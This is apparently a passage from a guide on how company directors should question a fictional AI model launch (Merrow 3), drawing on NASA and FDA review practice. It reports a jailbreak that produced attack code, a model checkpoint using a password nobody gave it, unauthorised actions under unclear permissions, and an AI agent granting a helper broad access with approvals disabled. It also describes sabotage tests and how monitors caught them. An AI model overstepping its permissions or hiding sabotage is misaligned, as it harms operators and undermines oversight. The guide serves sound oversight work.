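The directors should then ask whether anyone has changed the tasks or the scoring since October. In January, staff removed four tasks because the model could solve them with a trick, and it had solved all four. With those tasks included, the score would have been 33 of 54, or 61%. Removing them may well have been right, but staff did it after seeing the results, and the change moved the score from just above the threshold to just below it.

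### 3. How hard did you try to make the model succeed?

A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed. "We used our standard setup" doesn't show that they did. The directors need to know what tools and how much time the model had, whether it could refuse, and what happened when testers gave it more help.

Merrow 3 had two hours for each task. In six of its 21 failures, it was still making progress when time ran out. If it had finished all six, it would have scored 35 of 50, or 70%. A good follow-up is to ask staff to rerun those six without the limit, which would take about a day.

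### 4. How far could the true figure be from the score?

Management is correct that 58% is below 60%, but that doesn't establish that Merrow 3 is below the threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 71%, so the test hasn't ruled out that the model is at or above the threshold. A strong answer would include this without prompting. One more solved task would have brought the score to 60%, and a model that solves 60% of such tasks on average would solve 29 or fewer on this test more than 40% of the time.

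Distinguishing 58% from 60% with any confidence would take about 2,300 similar tasks, so a reviewer would do better to ask what the company would do differently if the true figure were 65% than to ask for more testing. The company would switch on the stricter safeguards, which are already built. Treating Merrow 3 as High is therefore less work than trying to prove that it isn't.

### 5. What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

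The directors need to know how well the safeguards hold up against a persistent attacker. On 24 February, testers found a jailbreak that got Merrow 3 to write working attack code. "We fixed it" is a weak answer, and "we now block it 98% of the time" is only a little better. If the jailbreak still works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

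A strong answer would state how often testers succeed over many attempts on the version customers will get, when they change their approach after each refusal. Management can't give that answer because nobody has tried the repaired jailbreak on RC3.

The directors should ask whether staff made the repair by training the model or by adding a classifier around it. The newer checkpoint may have partly lost a repair made by training. A classifier is more likely to have survived the change, but staff still need to check.

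NASA distinguishes standard open work, which crews always finish after the review, from non-standard open work, such as a test that should already be complete. It requires a written exception for non-standard work that will still be open at its final review, and the missing retest would need one under the same rule. The exception must include a description of the work, the risk it poses, someone responsible and an expected completion date.

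### 6. You saw no failures. How many could there still be?

The reviewer asks this question to turn a clean result into a number that directors can weigh. Four hundred runs without a failure are far too few to show that "the model doesn't do this." By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/400, or 0.75%. The company expects two million uses in the first month, so the result is consistent with anything from zero to 15,000 unauthorised actions in that month. A strong answer would include that range and explain how closely the runs resembled what customers will do.

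To bring the limit down to 100 in two million uses, staff would need 60,000 clean runs. They can't do that by Thursday, so the directors should next ask what is the worst that one of those actions could do and what would stop it. If Merrow 3 can't move money or delete data without a person's approval, the directors can tolerate more uncertainty about how often it oversteps.

### 7. Which outsiders disagree with you?

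Management writes in its summary that the outside evaluator "broadly confirmed" the company's results. One director asks for the evaluator's own report and finds that Merrow 3 took two unauthorised actions in 120 runs. In both cases, the list of systems the model was allowed to access was incomplete.

Management replies that the evaluator's setup was unrealistic. This may be true, but it is a weak answer unless management has held its own 400 runs to the same standard. If both sets of runs had been equally risky, the chance of both failures falling among the evaluator's 120 would be only about 5%. The unclear permissions are therefore a likely cause, and customers often give unclear permissions.

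In a strong answer, management would compare the two setups, suggest what caused the difference and report a test of that explanation. The directors can then ask what happened when staff ran the evaluator's scenarios themselves, with all the safeguards on. Merrow's staff haven't done this.

### 8. Which of your own staff disagree?

The people who built the tests often know best where the tests are weak. The directors need to read any objection in the objector's own words, alongside management's reply, because a summary such as "the team is aligned" doesn't show what those people think.

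NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* defines a dissent as a disagreement that someone thinks is important enough for higher management to decide, and asks to have recorded. Under the flight readiness plan, a review member can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or dissent formally. Anyone in the programme can dissent. The chair and a representative of the dissenter's organisation then present the agreed facts and both positions to more senior managers, and NASA allows appeals up to its administrator.

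Rules like these are not enough. NASA already had them when the same programme launched Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft, with two astronauts aboard in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and the astronauts eventually came home on another spacecraft. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, investigators interviewed 66 people about how the programme had handled the flight. Some thought managers had presented data so optimistically that it amounted to lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

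The only dissent recorded in Merrow's file is a footnote that reads, "One reviewer suggested further testing." The directors should follow up by speaking to that reviewer without her managers present. She tells them that an earlier checkpoint, trained the same way as RC3, had used a password nobody had given it. They should also ask her whether any colleagues had doubts and kept quiet.

### 9. What has the model done inside the company?

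Employees' use is often the best evidence of how a model behaves in real work, but it also carries risks. Management reports that 300 employees have used Merrow 3 for five weeks and like it. This answer is weak because people can like a model that takes shortcuts on their behalf. A strong answer would list the systems the model could reach, every incident, and any permissions that staff removed as a result.

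The directors also need to find out how long employees have used the version up for release. For RC3, the answer is one day.

Permissions need close attention when a model sets up other agents. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. A director could ask who at Merrow's developer would notice if RC3 did the same.

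### 10. What would you test if you had two more weeks?

Few managers will admit that a deadline has affected their judgement, so it is better to ask what they left out. "Nothing that would change the decision" is a weak answer from people who haven't tested the release version. Merrow's head of testing gives a strong one:

| Unfinished test | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The repaired jailbreak on RC3 | 1 day |
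| The six hacking tasks that ran out of time | 1 day |
| The 400 runs again on RC3 | 2 days |
| The outside evaluation again on RC3 | 2 weeks |

The reviewer should then ask who would lose what if the launch moved by a week. The only firm commitment was the chief executive's plan to demonstrate Merrow 3 at a conference on the 11th.

NASA acknowledged that it had let its goal of having two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions on Starliner. The launch date also kept slipping. The Space Review reports that for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch. A team that always expects to launch soon has little reason to start a long test. Investigators also warned that repeatedly moving a date by small amounts harms a team, so a committee that wants a delay should probably ask for one long enough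 that the date won't have to move again.

### 11. Which result after launch will make you act?

Management promises to "monitor closely", but this doesn't commit anyone to a specific action. The directors want a number that triggers action, the name of a person who can act on it alone, a deadline, and the date of the last drill. The company does have a trigger of 20 serious flags in a day. Two million uses a month is about 65,000 a day, so the upper limit of 0.75% would mean nearly 500 unauthorised actions daily. If the monitor recognised them, the trigger would go off on the first day.

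The directors should then ask whether alerts reach someone promptly, because an alert that waits in a queue until morning would be of little use against a model that works through the night. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems and hide what it was doing. A sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly every successful case. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

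### 12. What would change your mind?

The reviewer should ask which results from the remaining tests would stop the launch. If none would, the tests are only a formality. "Any evidence of serious risk" is a weak answer because management would decide later what counts as serious. A strong answer specifies the results in advance, such as one harmful response when testers retry the repaired jailbreak, or one unauthorised payment.

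Real developers often don't go this far. OpenAI writes that it will not accept a further decline in how well it can monitor its models "beyond a limit", unless it has new ways to show that their alignment carries over to new situations. It doesn't give the limit, so its own committee could ask for the figure.

The question also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. During Starliner's flight, some staff felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe.

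In fairness, the reviewer should ask opponents the same question. Merrow's dissenting engineer says she would drop most of her objection if RC3 cleanly completed the 400 runs and another 400 in which its permissions were unclear. Management agrees that this test is reasonable, and it becomes the committee's most important condition.

### Putting the decision to a vote

Management has drafted a question for the directors: "Does the committee see no reason not to proceed on 11 March, subject to appropriate follow-up?" The wording contains a double negative, encourages a yes, and leaves "appropriate" undefined, so nobody could later establish what follow-up the committee had required.

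The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses outside committees to help it judge new medicines. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends finishing the discussion before voting on a neutral question with as few qualifiers as possible. Members should receive the question with their papers where possible. They vote at the same time so that early votes don't sway later ones, and the chair or an official then reads each name and vote into the record. Members can explain their votes afterwards. These committees only advise the FDA, so clear wording matters even more for a committee whose vote is binding.

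NASA polls every member of its review board and expects them to comment outside their own field. On an unfamiliar subject, members use their general experience to check that the participants have explored the facts and reached a logical conclusion. Similarly, a director who couldn't recognise a jailbreak can still point out that nobody has tried this one on RC3.

Merrow's chair replaces the draft with two questions. The first is "Should the company release RC3 to all customers on 11 March?" All five directors vote no. The second is "Should the company release RC3 from 18 March, without another meeting, if it meets the conditions in the minute?" Four vote yes and one votes no.

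### The minute

NASA keeps the signed poll, the briefing materials, a log of actions, an audio recording, and minutes "detailed enough to review discussions and decision logic". A company may not want to keep a recording, but its minute should show someone who missed the meeting what the directors decided and why. Merrow's minute reads as follows.

**Decision, 9 March.** The company will not release Merrow 3 on 11 March. It may release checkpoint RC3 to all customers from 18 March, once the chair has confirmed in writing that staff have met every condition below. If staff miss a condition or change the model's weights, this approval lapses and the decision returns to the committee.

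The papers are the draft system card, safeguards report and appendices of 4 March, the note on RC3 of 8 March, and the outside evaluator's full report of 2 March.

**Reasons**

The score of 29 out of 50 does not rule out the High threshold, so the company will treat Merrow 3 as High. Nobody has tested the repaired jailbreak on RC3 or checked whether RC3 stays within its authority.

| Condition | Owner | Due |
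|---|---|---|
| Switch on the High safeguards for all customers and confirm that they work | Head of safeguards | 15 March |
| Add a classifier for the repaired jailbreak, then try the jailbreak 300 times on RC3 with no harmful answer | Head of security testing | 15 March |
| Complete 400 runs on RC3 with clear permissions and 400 with unclear ones, with no unauthorised action | Head of alignment | 16 March |
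| Run the outside evaluator's scenarios on RC3 with all safeguards on, and send the directors every failure | Chief scientist | 16 March |
| Hold an unannounced night drill in which the person on duty switches off the model's tools within an hour | Head of operations | 17 March |

The committee voted five to none against release on 11 March, and four to one for release from 18 March on these conditions. The secretary has attached each director's name and vote.

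**Dissent.** The director who voted against the second question wanted the whole committee to see the new results, because the chair alone will judge whether they meet the conditions. An engineer on the alignment team also dissents. Management accepted her request for 800 runs, but she would wait for the outside evaluator to repeat its test on RC3. The majority decided not to wait, because the High safeguards limit what the model can do in the meantime. The chair will explain the decision not to wait to the engineer in person by 10 March. The evaluator will report directly to the committee by 25 March, and the committee will meet on 26 March to decide whether the release should continue.
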